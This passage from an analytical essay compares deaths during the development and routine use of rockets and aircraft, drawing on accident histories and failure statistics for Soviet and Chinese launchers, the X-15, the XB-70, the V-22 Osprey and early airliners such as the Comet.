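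Nobody could establish which type of filter the 1980 rocket had carried, so the cause is probable but not proven. If a filter was to blame, the launcher's long run of successful flights was weak evidence that this rocket was safe, because those flights tested the shared design more than a part that only some of the rockets contained.

### Why so many people stood beside a fuelled rocket

The 1960 explosion killed 92 of the about 250 people nearby (37%) and the 1980 explosion killed 48 of 141 (34%), though the two groups had gathered for different reasons.

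At Baikonur the rules required everyone without an essential job to leave the pad after fuelling, but about 150 people stayed on the first evening. The safety officers could not make them leave while Nedelin, their commander, was there. Enforcing the rules would probably have saved many lives. At Plesetsk the launch team was at the pad to fuel the rocket for an ordinary launch. Clearing the pad of spectators would have made little difference, and protecting the team would have required a way to fuel the rocket remotely.

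The Kosmos-3M explosion of 1973 had features of both development and routine use. Crews had used this rocket at Plesetsk for about six years. Before a night launch, a faulty sensor led them to put in too much fuel, so they drained some and refuelled. The tank then apparently leaked, and the countdown stopped automatically 15 seconds before lift-off. Nearly three hours later, commanders sent two crews of 13 to the pad to make the rocket safe. It exploded two minutes after the second crew set out, and nine people died.

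Like the R-16's crew, the 1973 crew had to go to the pad to deal with a faulty rocket full of fuel. This should happen more often with new rockets, because they have more faults, but the type of rocket involved in 1973 had been in service for six years.

Secrecy also distorted the count for decades. Western newspapers reported an R-16 disaster within weeks, but the two Plesetsk explosions came to light only in 1989, when Western journalists saw a memorial in the nearby town, according to Deseret News. In 1988, an analyst would have put all the known deaths from these three Soviet accidents in development, but the correct share was 92 of 149 (62%).

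### The Long March accidents

The first Long March 3B began to tip over two seconds after lift-off. It flew almost horizontally and crashed 20 seconds later, 1,850 metres from the pad, beside the launch centre's residential area. The Space Review's *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 1)* reports that investigators traced the failure to one poor electrical connection in the guidance system.

Chen explains in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster (part 2)* that the destruct system on rockets launched from Xichang did not work for the first 15 seconds of flight. This protected the launch site but left ground controllers only seven seconds to destroy the rocket before it hit the ground near people's homes.

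FlightGlobal first reported an official toll of four dead and 52 injured. Flight International later published a higher official toll of six dead and 57 injured. Some Western media speculated that as many as 500 people had died, partly because a smuggled video showed rows of flattened houses. Chen considers hundreds of deaths very unlikely. The nearest large village probably had between 500 and 1,000 residents at the time, and its population kept growing afterwards. Farmers told reporters that the authorities had evacuated villages before launches since 1984. This evidence makes the high estimate of 100 deaths look doubtful, though it doesn't confirm that exactly six people died.

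An accident in January 1995, when debris from a Long March 2E killed six people, may have saved lives at a launch the following year. Contractors who had seen the 1995 explosion told frightening stories about it, Smithsonian Magazine reports, and managers at the American companies behind the 1996 satellite forbade their staff to watch from their hotel roof. They sent everyone to a building away from the expected flight path. The rocket crashed and wrecked the hotel. Several Chinese engineers in a nearby building had ignored the order to evacuate, and the blast killed one of them on the stairs as he went up to the roof to watch.

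The Long March 3B accident is also hard to classify. It happened on the rocket's maiden flight, which normally means development, but the rocket was carrying a commercial communications satellite. Launchers have no single certificate like an airliner's to mark the start of routine use, and a customer who puts a satellite on the first flight has arguably accepted the rocket for its intended work. Counting the accident as routine use would lower development's share of deaths from 66% (122 of 185) to 63% (116 of 185). With the high estimates, the share would fall from 87% to 67% (324 of 487).

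### Other hard cases and missing deaths

On 24 October 1963, exactly three years after the R-16 explosion, a launch crew was descending into a missile silo at Baikonur in a lift. Oxygen had leaked from an R-9 missile, and a spark from an electrical panel started a fire that killed seven people. Their work resembled military service because they were preparing a missile for launch in a silo, but they were doing it at a test range. Development's share of deaths is 129 of 192 (67%) if these seven are counted as development deaths, and 122 of 192 (64%) if they are counted under routine use.

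Smaller accidents make even less difference. Seven smaller accidents during development killed 15 people. Six people died in a fire in an experimental Indian rocket motor, three from nitrogen exposure during a rehearsal for the first Space Shuttle launch, and two from a nitrogen leak during tests of Europe's Ariane 5. The other four died in separate accidents while working on Soviet, American and Japanese rockets.

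Five small accidents in routine use killed nine people. A static spark ignited the upper stage of an American Delta rocket in 1964 and killed three. Two people died cleaning a propellant tank at Plesetsk in 2013, and two more died in Kazakhstan in 2017 after falling debris started a wildfire. A sounding rocket killed a technician in Sweden. *Soyuz launch a failure* (Clark, 2002) reports that a Soyuz fell back near its pad in 2002 and killed one person. Across all 12 accidents, 137 of the 209 deaths occurred during development, which is still 66%.

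These counts leave out falls and other building-site accidents because rockets didn't cause them. In May 2026, for example, a collapsing beam killed a contractor at SpaceX's Texas launch site.

Military accidents are a much larger gap. Compilers of spaceflight accident lists usually exclude missile tests and military operations, but tend to make exceptions for the R-16 and the R-9. Applying the exclusion consistently would remove the R-16 and leave development with 30 of 93 deaths (32%). Including all missiles would add accidents at operational silos, such as the 1965 fire in a Titan II silo near Searcy, Arkansas, that killed 53 workers who were modifying the silo. Counting that fire alone as maintenance, and therefore as routine use, would lower development's share from 66% to 122 of 238 (51%).

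Including factory deaths could bring development's share of rocket deaths close to zero. By one estimate, six people died producing each operational V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, and production for service is not development under the definition used here.

### How often new launchers fail

Lost rockets far outnumber fatal accidents, so they show more clearly how risk changes with experience. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) looked at the first two flights of new American launchers from 1980 to 2017. They counted 15 failures in 151 launches, or about 1 in 10, with a confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. These include some failed missions that would not count as a major loss.

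Two of their choices probably make the result look better than it would for an entirely new rocket. They excluded developers with fewer than five successful launches, and they counted a rocket as new if it had a different upper stage or arrangement of boosters. Nine versions of the Atlas 5 therefore appear as separate new rockets, although they had much in common.

Cross and Vesely then estimated the risk for a hypothetical two-stage rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid-fuel boosters. They combined the early failure rates of its parts, including engines, electronics and the mechanisms that separate the stages. They estimated a 13.4% chance of failure on the first flight, or about 1 in 7, falling to 1 in 14 after one success and 1 in 75 after ten.

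This curve applies only to a rocket that has not yet failed. Multiplying the chances of success on the first ten flights gives about 65%, so roughly one such rocket in three would fail at least once in those flights. The method also gives a lower estimate of risk for rockets with proven parts. For example, if the boosters and upper-stage engines have already flown on other rockets, the estimated risk of the first flight drops from 13.4% to about 9%.

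Six more recent first flights killed no one, though three of them failed. The American Vulcan and Europe's Ariane 6 reached orbit on their first attempts in 2024, as did Blue Origin's New Glenn in January 2025. Japan's KAIROS in 2024, and Germany's Spectrum and Australia's Eris in 2025, all failed within a minute of lift-off. The three that failed came from companies that had never reached orbit, but so did New Glenn.

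### What share of failures falls in the first ten flights

Three families of uncrewed launchers follow curves similar to the one Benjamin and colleagues fitted to the Space Shuttle: the Soviet Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, the American Atlas, and the American Delta. Their starting risks are higher than the Shuttle's, up to 72% for Soyuz and Molniya, but their risk also halves about every 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to every programme's policy of fixing each unexpected fault as soon as it caused trouble.

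If that rate holds throughout a production run of N flights, the share of failures in the first ten is

(1 − e^(−0.18)) / (1 − e^(−0.018N))

As with the Shuttle, the starting risk makes no difference to the share. Over very many flights, however, the risk in the formula falls almost to zero, which no real rocket achieves. For Soyuz and Molniya, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a second curve to the risks that engineers already understood. It starts at 7.3% and declines much more slowly. The table switches to this curve where the two meet, at about flight 134. Its last column uses Cross and Vesely's estimates for the first ten flights and an assumed constant risk of 1 in 75 after that.

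| Length of production run | First ten flights as a share of all flights | Share of failures, risk halving every 40 flights | Share of failures, Cross and Vesely's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flights | 50% | 54% | 76% |
| 100 flights | 10% | 20% | 26% |
| 1,500 flights | 0.7% | 8% | 2% |

The first ten flights account for more than half of the expected failures of a rocket that flies 20 times, but less than 10% for one that flies 1,500 times, even though each early flight is much more dangerous than a later one. Most of the improvement in reliability happens within a few flights in Cross and Vesely's model, but takes dozens in the other.

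Counting a rocket's first ten flights as development is also a broad definition, since customers often launch satellites on it much earlier. If development ends after the second flight, its share of the failures expected over 100 flights falls from 26% to 13%, based on Cross and Vesely's estimates.

### Why deaths do not follow failures

Benjamin and colleagues report 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Only a handful killed anyone. Even a new or unreliable rocket kills no one if it explodes over an empty ocean.

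Most of the deadliest accidents happened without a launch. Of the 185 deaths in the seven main accidents, 173 (94%) occurred before lift-off or in a ground test. The clearest case is the Vostok-2M, whose flight record gave almost no indication of the danger to the people fuelling it. It had failed only once in flight over 16 years, yet it killed 48 people on the ground.

The death toll from an in-flight failure depends largely on what lies below the rocket. By February 1996 China had lost three commercial satellites in nine launches since 1990, according to FlightGlobal, and at least two of those failures killed people. The Xichang launch site had villages within a few kilometres of the pad, some under the flight path. The same failures might have killed nobody at a coastal site with a cleared danger area.

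Clearing the pad before risky tests reduces deaths in development, and fuelling rockets remotely reduces deaths in both development and routine use, but neither prevents launch failures. The share of a rocket's deaths that occur in development can therefore change without any change in its reliability.

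## The X-15, the XB-70 and other aircraft that never entered service

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. NASA counts 199 flights and one death. Major Michael Adams died on the 191st flight, in November 1967. The XB-70 was a large supersonic aircraft that made 129 flights between 1964 and 1969. Two people died when a fighter collided with an XB-70 in June 1966.

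Neither the X-15 (1 death) nor the XB-70 (2 deaths) entered service, so the development share is 100% for both. It would be 100% however many people had died, so the causes of the accidents and the accident rates are more informative.

### Michael Adams's last flight

A B-52 bomber released Adams's X-15 at 45,000 feet on the morning of 15 November 1967. The aircraft carried several experiments, including a wingtip probe that nobody had operated on a high-altitude flight before. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, electricity began to arc from the probe's motor and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams reported that warning lights had come on for his computer and instruments.

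He then switched his main attitude display to a second mode, which pilots used only occasionally, for precise pointing. He rocked the wings so that a camera could scan the horizon, but he rolled too far, and the nose began drifting to the right. The aircraft was 15 degrees off course at the top of the climb, at 266,000 feet, and within about 30 seconds it was flying sideways. Adams had taken direct control of the small thrusters that steered the X-15 in thin air, but he did not correct the drift, and he seems to have read the display as if it were still in its normal mode.

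The control room had no display of the X-15's heading. Controllers told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin. He was then at about 230,000 feet, flying at about five times the speed of sound. Pilots had no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin, and engineers knew nothing about how it would spin at supersonic speed, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*.

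The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, diving upside down, and Adams still had a good chance of landing it. Then the automatic control system began swinging the control surfaces back and forth to their limits. The resulting forces broke the aircraft apart less than five minutes after launch.

The accident board blamed Adams's failure to notice the drift on distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues put more of the blame on the equipment and the organisation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Managers had not required environmental testing of the probe because they did not consider it "flight critical". Ground controllers had seen erratic data and heard Adams report several malfunctions, and could very likely have saved the flight by calling it off.

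This accident fits Benjamin and colleagues' distinction between known and underappreciated risks well. Engineers knew that the control system tended to oscillate, but nobody understood the supersonic spin. The 190 earlier flights without a death had not removed either danger. They were also poor evidence about the probe, since a research aircraft can carry new equipment on any flight.

### One death in 199 flights

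The X-15 had one death in 199 flights, or about 5 per 1,000. With only one death, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1 in 7,900 flights to 1 in 36. There would still have been an 18% chance of at least one fatal flight if the true risk had been 1 in 1,000, and a 9% chance of no more than one if it had been 1 in 50. These calculations assume that every flight was equally dangerous, which is unlikely because the programme kept changing speeds, altitudes and experiments.

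The F-100A, a supersonic fighter, provides a rough comparison with service flying in the same era. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), an official history of testing at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the fighter was entering service by late 1954. Within a short time, four broke up in the air and two pilots died. Just over 70 had been built by then.

At the X-15's rate, two deaths would take about 400 flights, or fewer than six for each F-100A. The fleet probably flew more than that, so the X-15 was probably more dangerous per flight than a fighter with a serious design fault. But at the low end of the interval for the X-15's rate, two deaths would take nearly 16,000 flights, or about 225 per F-100A, and it is much less clear that the fleet had flown that often.

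The difference is clearer per hour, because X-15 flights were short. The longest lasted nearly 12½ minutes, according to DVIDS, a US military news service, so all 199 flights took less than 42 hours. The Marine Corps Osprey has recently had one serious accident per 39,000 flight hours. On that measure the X-15 was more than 900 times as dangerous, or over 20 times at the low end of the interval. The two aircraft are half a century apart and did different work, so the comparison mainly shows how much research flying differed from modern military service.

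### The XB-70 collision

The Air Force cancelled its planned XB-70 bomber but ordered two of the aircraft purely for testing, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *North American XB-70 Valkyrie*. On 8 June 1966, after a scheduled test mission, one of them joined a formation of aircraft with General Electric engines. A company representative had asked for publicity photographs and film, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *XB-70 June 8, 1966*.

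Joe Walker, a NASA pilot who had flown the X-15 to its record altitude, was flying an F-104 fighter close to the XB-70's wingtip. The two aircraft collided about a minute after the film cameras stopped. Walker and the XB-70's copilot, Major Carl Cross, died. The XB-70's pilot, Al White, ejected and survived with serious injuries.

NASA's *June 8, 1966* attributes the collision to the swirling air behind the XB-70's wingtip, which caught Walker's F-104. Merlin's *Lessons of History*, a set of accident case studies, says instead that the F-104 drifted into the wingtip, possibly because Walker accidentally moved the stick. Walker had few visual references for judging his distance, and the formation had stayed together for 45 minutes instead of the planned 30. The director of the Air Force test team had approved the session without asking his superiors, although the XB-70's manufacturer had initially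 objected.

It is debatable whether these were development deaths. Nobody was testing anything at the time, and a similar photo session could have killed the crew of a bomber in service. The accident revealed more about supervision than about the XB-70's design. But training crashes count under routine use even when the aircraft works perfectly, so avoidable accidents with a prototype should count under development.

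Walker's death is harder to classify than Cross's because Walker was flying an F-104, a type already in service. Assigning his death to the F-104 would leave the XB-70 with 1 of 1 death in development, so the XB-70's development share is 100% whether or not his death is included. Excluding the publicity flight altogether would leave the XB-70 with no deaths and an undefined share.

The unit of exposure makes more difference. The XB-70 had one fatal accident in 129 flights, which is slightly worse than the X-15's one in 199, but with only one fatal accident in each program, that difference could easily be due to chance. Per flight hour, the X-15's rate was at least six times that of the XB-70, which flew for a total of 252 hours and 28 minutes according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

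### Other deaths at Edwards

Edwards Air Force Base takes its name from Captain Glen Edwards, who died with four other men in June 1948. They were flying a prototype of the YB-49, a jet bomber shaped like a single large wing, which never went into production.

The X-2, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had an even worse record of losses. Bell built two and lost both, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *X-2 September 27, 1956*. One caught fire beneath the bomber carrying it and fell into Lake Ontario before its first powered flight. In the other, Captain Mel Apt became the first person to exceed Mach 3, then lost control on the way back to base. He ejected in the escape capsule but briefly lost consciousness and could not get out before it hit the ground.

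Apt was flying the X-2 for the first time. Wind-tunnel studies and simulations had already suggested severe stability problems near Mach 3. He encountered inertia coupling, in which motion about one axis of a fast aircraft sets off violent motion about the others. The same problem had nearly killed Chuck Yeager in another research aircraft almost three years earlier.

Death totals for the base are unreliable. The Air Force Flight Test Center counts at least 13 deaths in 1948, which it calls a particularly tragic year, and warns that the surviving records are very incomplete. Popular accounts often give a figure of 62 pilots killed at Edwards in 1952. That is nearly five times the official count for 1948, so if it were right, it would be odd for the Center to single out 1948. The gaps in the records make it impossible to rule out the higher figure, but it is too doubtful to use in a count.

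Even a reliable count of test-pilot deaths would not give the number of development deaths. NASA's research centre at Edwards commemorates four pilots, only two of whom died in aircraft they were testing or using for research. Howard Lilly crashed in 1948 when parts of his research aircraft's engine failed and cut the control cables, and Adams died in the X-15. Of the other two, Walker died in the F-104, and Richard Gray died in 1982 while practising in a training aircraft.

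Test flying later became much safer, at least in deaths per year. By 2010 about one US Air Force test pilot died every two to three years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Airforce* (2010). Even in the early days, some immature aircraft were tested without a high death toll. The engines of America's first jet aircraft, the XP-59A, often cut out in flight, yet its test programme in the 1940s had no serious accident. Its pilots flew beside a 44-square-mile dry lake bed and could glide down to land on it. As with rockets, the surroundings partly determined whether a failure killed anyone.

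### Pooling these aircraft with aircraft that served

Adding the X-15 and XB-70 to a sample of aircraft that entered service raises the development share. The size of the increase depends on how the sample is combined, as the Osprey and the Boeing 737 MAX show:

| Aircraft in the sample | Pooled development share | Average of the aircraft's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey and 737 MAX | 30 of 411 deaths (7%) | 23% |
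| The same, plus the X-15 and XB-70 | 33 of 414 deaths (8%) | 62% |

Three extra deaths hardly change the pooled share, but they nearly triple the average across aircraft. A list of famous test programmes can therefore make development look like the deadlier phase for a typical aircraft, because many of the aircraft on the list never entered service.

Leaving out aircraft that never served causes the opposite bias, understating development's share of deaths. Suppose manufacturers build prototypes of ten fighter designs. Test crashes kill two people in each of five designs, and the air force cancels three of those five. Each of the seven designs that enter service kills 20 people in use.

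| Invented fighters counted | Deaths in development | Deaths in routine use | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven that entered service | 4 | 140 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |
| All ten | 10 | 140 | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
| All ten, if none had been cancelled | 10 | 200 | 10 of 210 (4.8%) |

The total for all ten designs includes the six test deaths in the cancelled ones but not the 60 deaths in service that the cancellations prevented. The last row assumes the cancelled fighters would have been no more dangerous than the others. If their test crashes were a sign of worse designs, they would have killed more people in service, and testing's share of deaths would be below 4.8%.

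The real programmes do not fit this pattern neatly. The surviving XB-70 flew again five months after the collision. The X-15 made eight more flights after Adams died, and its funding ran out at the end of 1968, eleven days after snow stopped the last attempt at a 200th flight, as Smith recounts in *This month in Edwards history*. Many of the early jet prototypes at Edwards never went into production because they did not perform well enough. Cancellations often had little to do with deaths, so the missing years of service would not necessarily have been unusually dangerous.

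Adams's death is better classified as development, because the flights were still being used to learn how to control an aircraft at the X-15's speeds and altitudes, and no operator had accepted it for regular service. The death could arguably count as routine use, since research was the X-15's intended work and by 1967 it was carrying instruments to study the solar spectrum and collect tiny meteorites. That would make the X-15's development share 0 of 1 and move one of the 19 deaths in spaceflight from development to routine use.

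Research aircraft can also contribute to the development of other designs, which a separate death count for each aircraft does not show. Before the F-100A went into production, Pete Everest, who ran flight testing at Edwards, reported serious stability problems in the prototype and recommended substantial changes. The manufacturer got the Air Force to let operational pilots try the aircraft. These pilots, who had no training in finding such faults, praised its performance, and the Air Force ordered it into production.

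Inertia coupling caused the F-100A break-ups. It also made Walker lose control of the X-3, a research aircraft, in October 1954, but he recovered. The X-3's instruments recorded enough data for engineers to start working out the problem, and after further tests with an F-100A they recommended changes that led to a fix. If Walker had died, the X-3's development share would have been 100%, but his death would not have appeared in the F-100's record, even though his flight helped make that fighter safer.

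## Aircraft that went from testing into service: the Osprey and five airliners

The V-22 Osprey first flew in 1989 and, unlike the X-15 and the XB-70, eventually entered service. As the table shows, 30 of the 65 Osprey deaths occurred before the military declared it ready for initial operations in 2007, which gives it a development share of 46%. The other 35 occurred between then and July 2025.

| Osprey accident | Deaths | Main cause | Phase |
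|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 0 | Faulty wiring in the flight controls | Development |
| July 1992 | 7 | Engine failure | Development |
| April 2000, Arizona | 19 | Loss of lift in a fast descent | Development |
| December 2000, North Carolina | 4 | Burst hydraulic line and a software fault | Development |
| Various, 2007 to 2021 | 15 | Various | Routine use |
| March 2022, Norway | 4 | Pilot error | Routine use |
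| June 2022, California | 5 | Clutch failure | Routine use |
| August 2023, Australia | 3 | Pilot error | Routine use |
| November 2023, Japan | 8 | Gearbox failure | Routine use |

Most of these figures come from the Congressional Research Service. The Atlas News describes the 1991 crash, in which an engine housing struck the ground while the aircraft hovered at 15 feet.

Nobody died in an Osprey accident between December 2000 and the 2007 declaration. A press report from May 2001, kept by the Federation of American Scientists (2001), already gives the total number of deaths as 30. The development share would therefore still be 46% if we counted development as ending in September 2005, when the Pentagon approved full-rate production.

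### The two crashes of 2000

The Osprey that crashed in Arizona with 19 Marines aboard had entered vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses much of its lift. A rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air downwards. If the aircraft descends quickly with little forward speed, the rotor can sink into that air, which then circulates around the rotor's edge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Osprey Factor* reports that the official explanation for the crash was human error.

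The pilots were also flying in conditions that nobody had properly explored. General John Dailey led an independent review after the second crash, and his evidence appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Panel to Review the V-22 Program* (2002). Testers had cleared the Osprey to descend at up to 800 feet per minute at speeds of 40 knots or less, which was enough for the programme to move to its next phase. The Arizona aircraft was descending much faster. Dailey's panel wanted engineers to investigate vortex ring state fully before operational pilots flew the Osprey again.

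In the December crash, a hydraulic line burst and the flight-control software then malfunctioned. The aircraft hit the ground within 30 seconds. According to a Marine Corps briefing kept by the Federation of American Scientists (2001), investigators concluded that the crew had reacted correctly. They found earlier reports of hydraulic problems but no sign that anyone had known about the software fault.

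The Osprey had met all 13 of its key performance requirements and 230 of 241 lesser ones, and the Pentagon had come within a couple of weeks of approving full-rate production. Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive on the panel, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that military testers had once tried to find out how to break a machine, but that testing had become too much like "filling out a report card". He thought engineers should have looked harder for single failures that could destroy the aircraft, and should have tested the software in situations where something else had already gone wrong.

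Augustine thought the Osprey's accident rate was not much worse than that of other aircraft at the same stage. An early F-16 fighter usually had one person aboard when it crashed, but the Osprey that crashed in Arizona was full of Marines. If it had carried only four people, as the one that crashed in December did, development would account for 15 of 50 deaths, or 30% instead of 46%. The decision to carry troops on an aircraft still under evaluation explains a good part of the development share.

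### How dangerous testing was per hour

The Osprey fleet passed 25,000 flight hours on 9 March 2007, according to the manufacturer's press release, Bell Boeing's *CV-22 Crew at Kirtland Air Force Base Leads the Osprey Fleet* (2007). That date is close enough to the start of service to use 25,000 as the number of hours flown in development. Thirty deaths in 25,000 hours is a rate of 120 per 100,000 hours.

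The hours in service are less certain. *V-22 surpasses 600K flight hours* (2021), from the Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the Osprey programme, reports that the fleet reached 600,000 hours in February 2021, counting from the first flight. For later years, Laird's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) gives both 800,000 and 600,000 hours for the fleet. The higher figure fits better with the accident statistics. The Congressional Research Service's accident counts and rates for 2015 to 2024 imply about 430,000 hours for the Marine Corps and 95,000 for the Air Force, a combined average of about 52,000 a year. At that pace, the fleet would have reached roughly 800,000 hours by mid-2025, allowing for the months when it was grounded.

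| Period in service | Deaths | Hours | Deaths per 100,000 hours | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to early 2021 | 15 | 575,000 | 2.6 | 46 |
| 2007 to July 2025 | 35 | About 775,000 | 4.5 | 27 |

An hour of Osprey flying before 2007 was about 27 times as deadly as an hour afterwards. The deaths still divide almost evenly between the two periods because the fleet flew about 31 hours in service for every hour in development. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) gives "over 600,000" flight hours since 2007 but doesn't make clear whether that covers the whole fleet. If 600,000 is the total, the ratio falls to about 21.

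The split is different if we count destroyed aircraft instead of deaths. Representative Robert Garcia told a hearing in June 2024 that accidents had damaged 16 Ospreys beyond repair (House Oversight Committee, *Addressing Oversight and Safety Concerns in the Department of Defense's V-22 Osprey*, 2024). Four of the 16, or 25%, were lost in development. The hazard ratio for losses is only about 10, and with so few crashes it could plausibly be from 2 to 30.

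Unlike in crewed spaceflight, the accidents in development were the deadlier ones, with 7.5 deaths for every aircraft lost, against about three in service.

### The clutch and the gears

Mechanical failures caused two of the Osprey's four fatal crashes since 2022 and 13 of the 20 deaths. Both failures were in the system that carries power from the engines to the rotors.

The fault in the California crash was a hard clutch engagement, in which the clutch between an engine and its rotor gearbox slips, then suddenly grips again and sends a surge of power through the drive system. This happened on both sides of the aircraft and led to further failures, including in the shaft that lets one engine drive both rotors. The crew could not recover at low altitude.

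NAVAIR had first seen the problem in 2010. It redesigned the clutch and changed its procedures, but did not put effective protection in place until 2023, according to The Air Current (2025), an aviation news service. That year it limited the life of the part containing the clutch, because slips were happening in parts with more than 800 flight hours. The two parts in the California aircraft had flown 2,437 and 2,007 hours, the Congressional Research Service reports.

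Flight testing could easily have missed hard clutch engagements. NAVAIR's commander told Congress in June 2024 that there had been 19, or about one for every 40,000 hours flown. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in 25,000 hours is about 53%. The chance was probably higher in a young fleet, since worn clutches are more likely to slip.

The Japan crash began when a gear fractured in the left rotor gearbox. The probable cause was an inclusion, an impurity that leaves a weak point in the steel. Most failures of this kind happen early in a gear's life, according to The Air Current. The flaw lies in individual parts, as with the suspect fuel filters on the Vostok-2M rocket, so a long record with other gears is little evidence that a particular gear is sound.

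NAVAIR had known about the danger from inclusions for more than a decade. In *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony for GAO, Moldafsky (2026) notes that the programme office had not shared its earlier assessments of gearbox risk, which limited the chance to change guidance and training. The pilot in the Japan crash kept flying after several warnings of metal chips in the gearbox oil, and investigators held him partly responsible. The services have since told crews to land after fewer warnings.

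More testing before 2007 might not have found either fault. But the military knew about both by 2022, and the deaths had more to do with how slowly it acted than with too little testing.

### Whether the danger grew again in service

GAO and NAVAIR published separate reviews of the Osprey on the same day in December 2025. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) compares serious accident rates in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years with those in the eight years before. It includes any accident that costs at least $600,000, a broader category than the Class A mishaps described earlier. The Marine Corps rate rose 62%, from 8.58 to 13.93 per 100,000 hours, and the Air Force rate rose 75%, from 50.58 to 88.74.

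The figures for the two later years are based on only 18 accidents, so some of the rise could be chance. The death rate rose even more steeply. The 20 deaths since 2022 came in roughly 200,000 flight hours, or about 10 per 100,000, which is four times the rate between 2007 and early 2021. But those deaths happened in just four crashes, and one fewer crash would have lowered the rate considerably.

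NAVAIR concluded that the Osprey's cumulative risk "has been growing since initial fielding", according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). It found 28 unresolved risks, on average more than ten years old, that could destroy an aircraft or kill someone. A longer list of known risks may only mean that engineers have learned more about the aircraft, but seven of the 12 Class A mishaps in the previous four years involved failures of parts already known to be a problem.

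This could happen partly because NAVAIR, which certifies the Navy's aircraft, enforces its safety standards strictly when it first certifies an aircraft but does not regularly check whether the aircraft still meets them as risks build up. By the time of the review, 12 of the Osprey's potentially catastrophic risks were likely to occur at least once per million flight hours. The F-35 fighter, which has more unresolved catastrophic risks in total, had two that were this likely.

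Parts also wore out much sooner than their designers expected. In Military Times' *V-22 Osprey at risk of more catastrophic mishaps, Navy review finds* (2025), Anthony Krockel, a retired Marine colonel who flew the Osprey for eight years, described a part meant to last 10,000 hours that lasted about 2,000. The extra repairs used up spare parts and took maintenance crews away from other work.

The V-22 Joint Program Office says the programme has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks and made 176 safety-related hardware changes since 2006, and NAVAIR (2025) reaffirmed that the aircraft was airworthy under existing controls. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *NAVAIR affirms Osprey safety* (2025) gives target dates for the remaining fixes of 2033 for the gearboxes and 2034 for the redesigned part that contains the clutch. Engineers expect the new gears to prevent 85% of catastrophic failures caused by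 inclusions, but the risk would still be above one such failure per million hours.

### The case for the Osprey

Laird argues that coverage of the Osprey relies too heavily on crashes from more than twenty years ago and does not distinguish prototypes from the mature aircraft. One of those crashes led to testing after 2000 that showed a pilot can escape vortex ring state by tilting the rotors forward about 15 degrees.

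The complaint has some merit. Glenn Grothman, the subcommittee's chairman, opened the 2024 hearing by saying that more than 50 service members had died in Osprey crashes since the aircraft became operational. The correct number was no more than 35, so his figure must have included many who died in development.

This argument is weaker against GAO, whose accident data leave out the development years. Laird also relies on the Marine Corps record, in which the Osprey has 2.56 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, slightly below the average of 2.67 for all Marine aircraft. The Air Force version has a rate of 11.55, seven times the average for that service. It flies special operations missions, often into rough landing sites, which may account for part of the difference.

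Laird argues more broadly that accident rates have risen across several military fleets because crews fly less and maintenance is underfunded. Moldafsky reports that, of the 242 causes the services gave for serious Osprey accidents, 138 were human errors in operating the aircraft and 73 were equipment failures. Those figures support Laird's emphasis on people and training, but an accident can have several causes, and the two mechanical crashes show that the design still mattered. His claim that limiting how long each clutch stays in service effectively solved the problem is hard to reconcile with NAVAIR's plan to replace the part by 2034.

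### Five airliners

Airliners usually carry passengers only after a regulator has certified them, so it is much less likely that a large share of their deaths will occur during development. Four of the five airliners below had no deaths in testing.

| Airliner | Deaths in development | Deaths in routine use | Development share | First fatal accident after passenger service began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
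| Comet 1 | 0 | 110 | 0 of 110 (0%) | After 10 months |
| Concorde | 0 | 113 | 0 of 113 (0%) | After 24 years |
| Tu-144 | 16 | 0 | 16 of 16 (100%) | None in service |
| 737 MAX | 0 | 346 | 0 of 346 (0%) | After 17 months |
| 787 | 0 | 260 | 0 of 260 (0%) | After 13 years |

These counts include people killed on the ground. Across the five airliners, 16 of 845 deaths (2%) occurred during development, all from Tu-144 crashes. The five are famous aircraft, not a representative sample, and other airliners have had fatal accidents in testing. In 1963, a prototype of the British BAC One-Eleven stalled and crashed on a test flight, killing all seven people aboard.

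The Comet and the 737 MAX had their first fatal accidents within a year and a half of entering service, but Concorde and the 787 went more than a decade without one.

### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. The first version had four fatal accidents in two years. Metal fatigue caused two of them, near the Italian islands of Elba in January 1954 and Stromboli that April. Those two accidents killed 56 people in total.

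A Comet's pressurised cabin stretched slightly on each climb and relaxed on each descent. Cracks grew from highly stressed metal near the corners of openings in the fuselage until the cabin burst. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the other about 900, according to the British public inquiry of 1955. Engineers at Farnborough reproduced the failure by putting a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raising and lowering its cabin pressure. The cabin broke after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had made in service.

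Ordinary flight testing was very unlikely to reveal this fatigue problem, because a prototype that flew once a day would have needed two and a half years to make 900 flights. A ground test could have revealed it, and de Havilland had run one in which a section of cabin survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But the engineers had already used that section for a strength test at about twice the normal pressure. The overload had stretched the metal at the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a new Comet.

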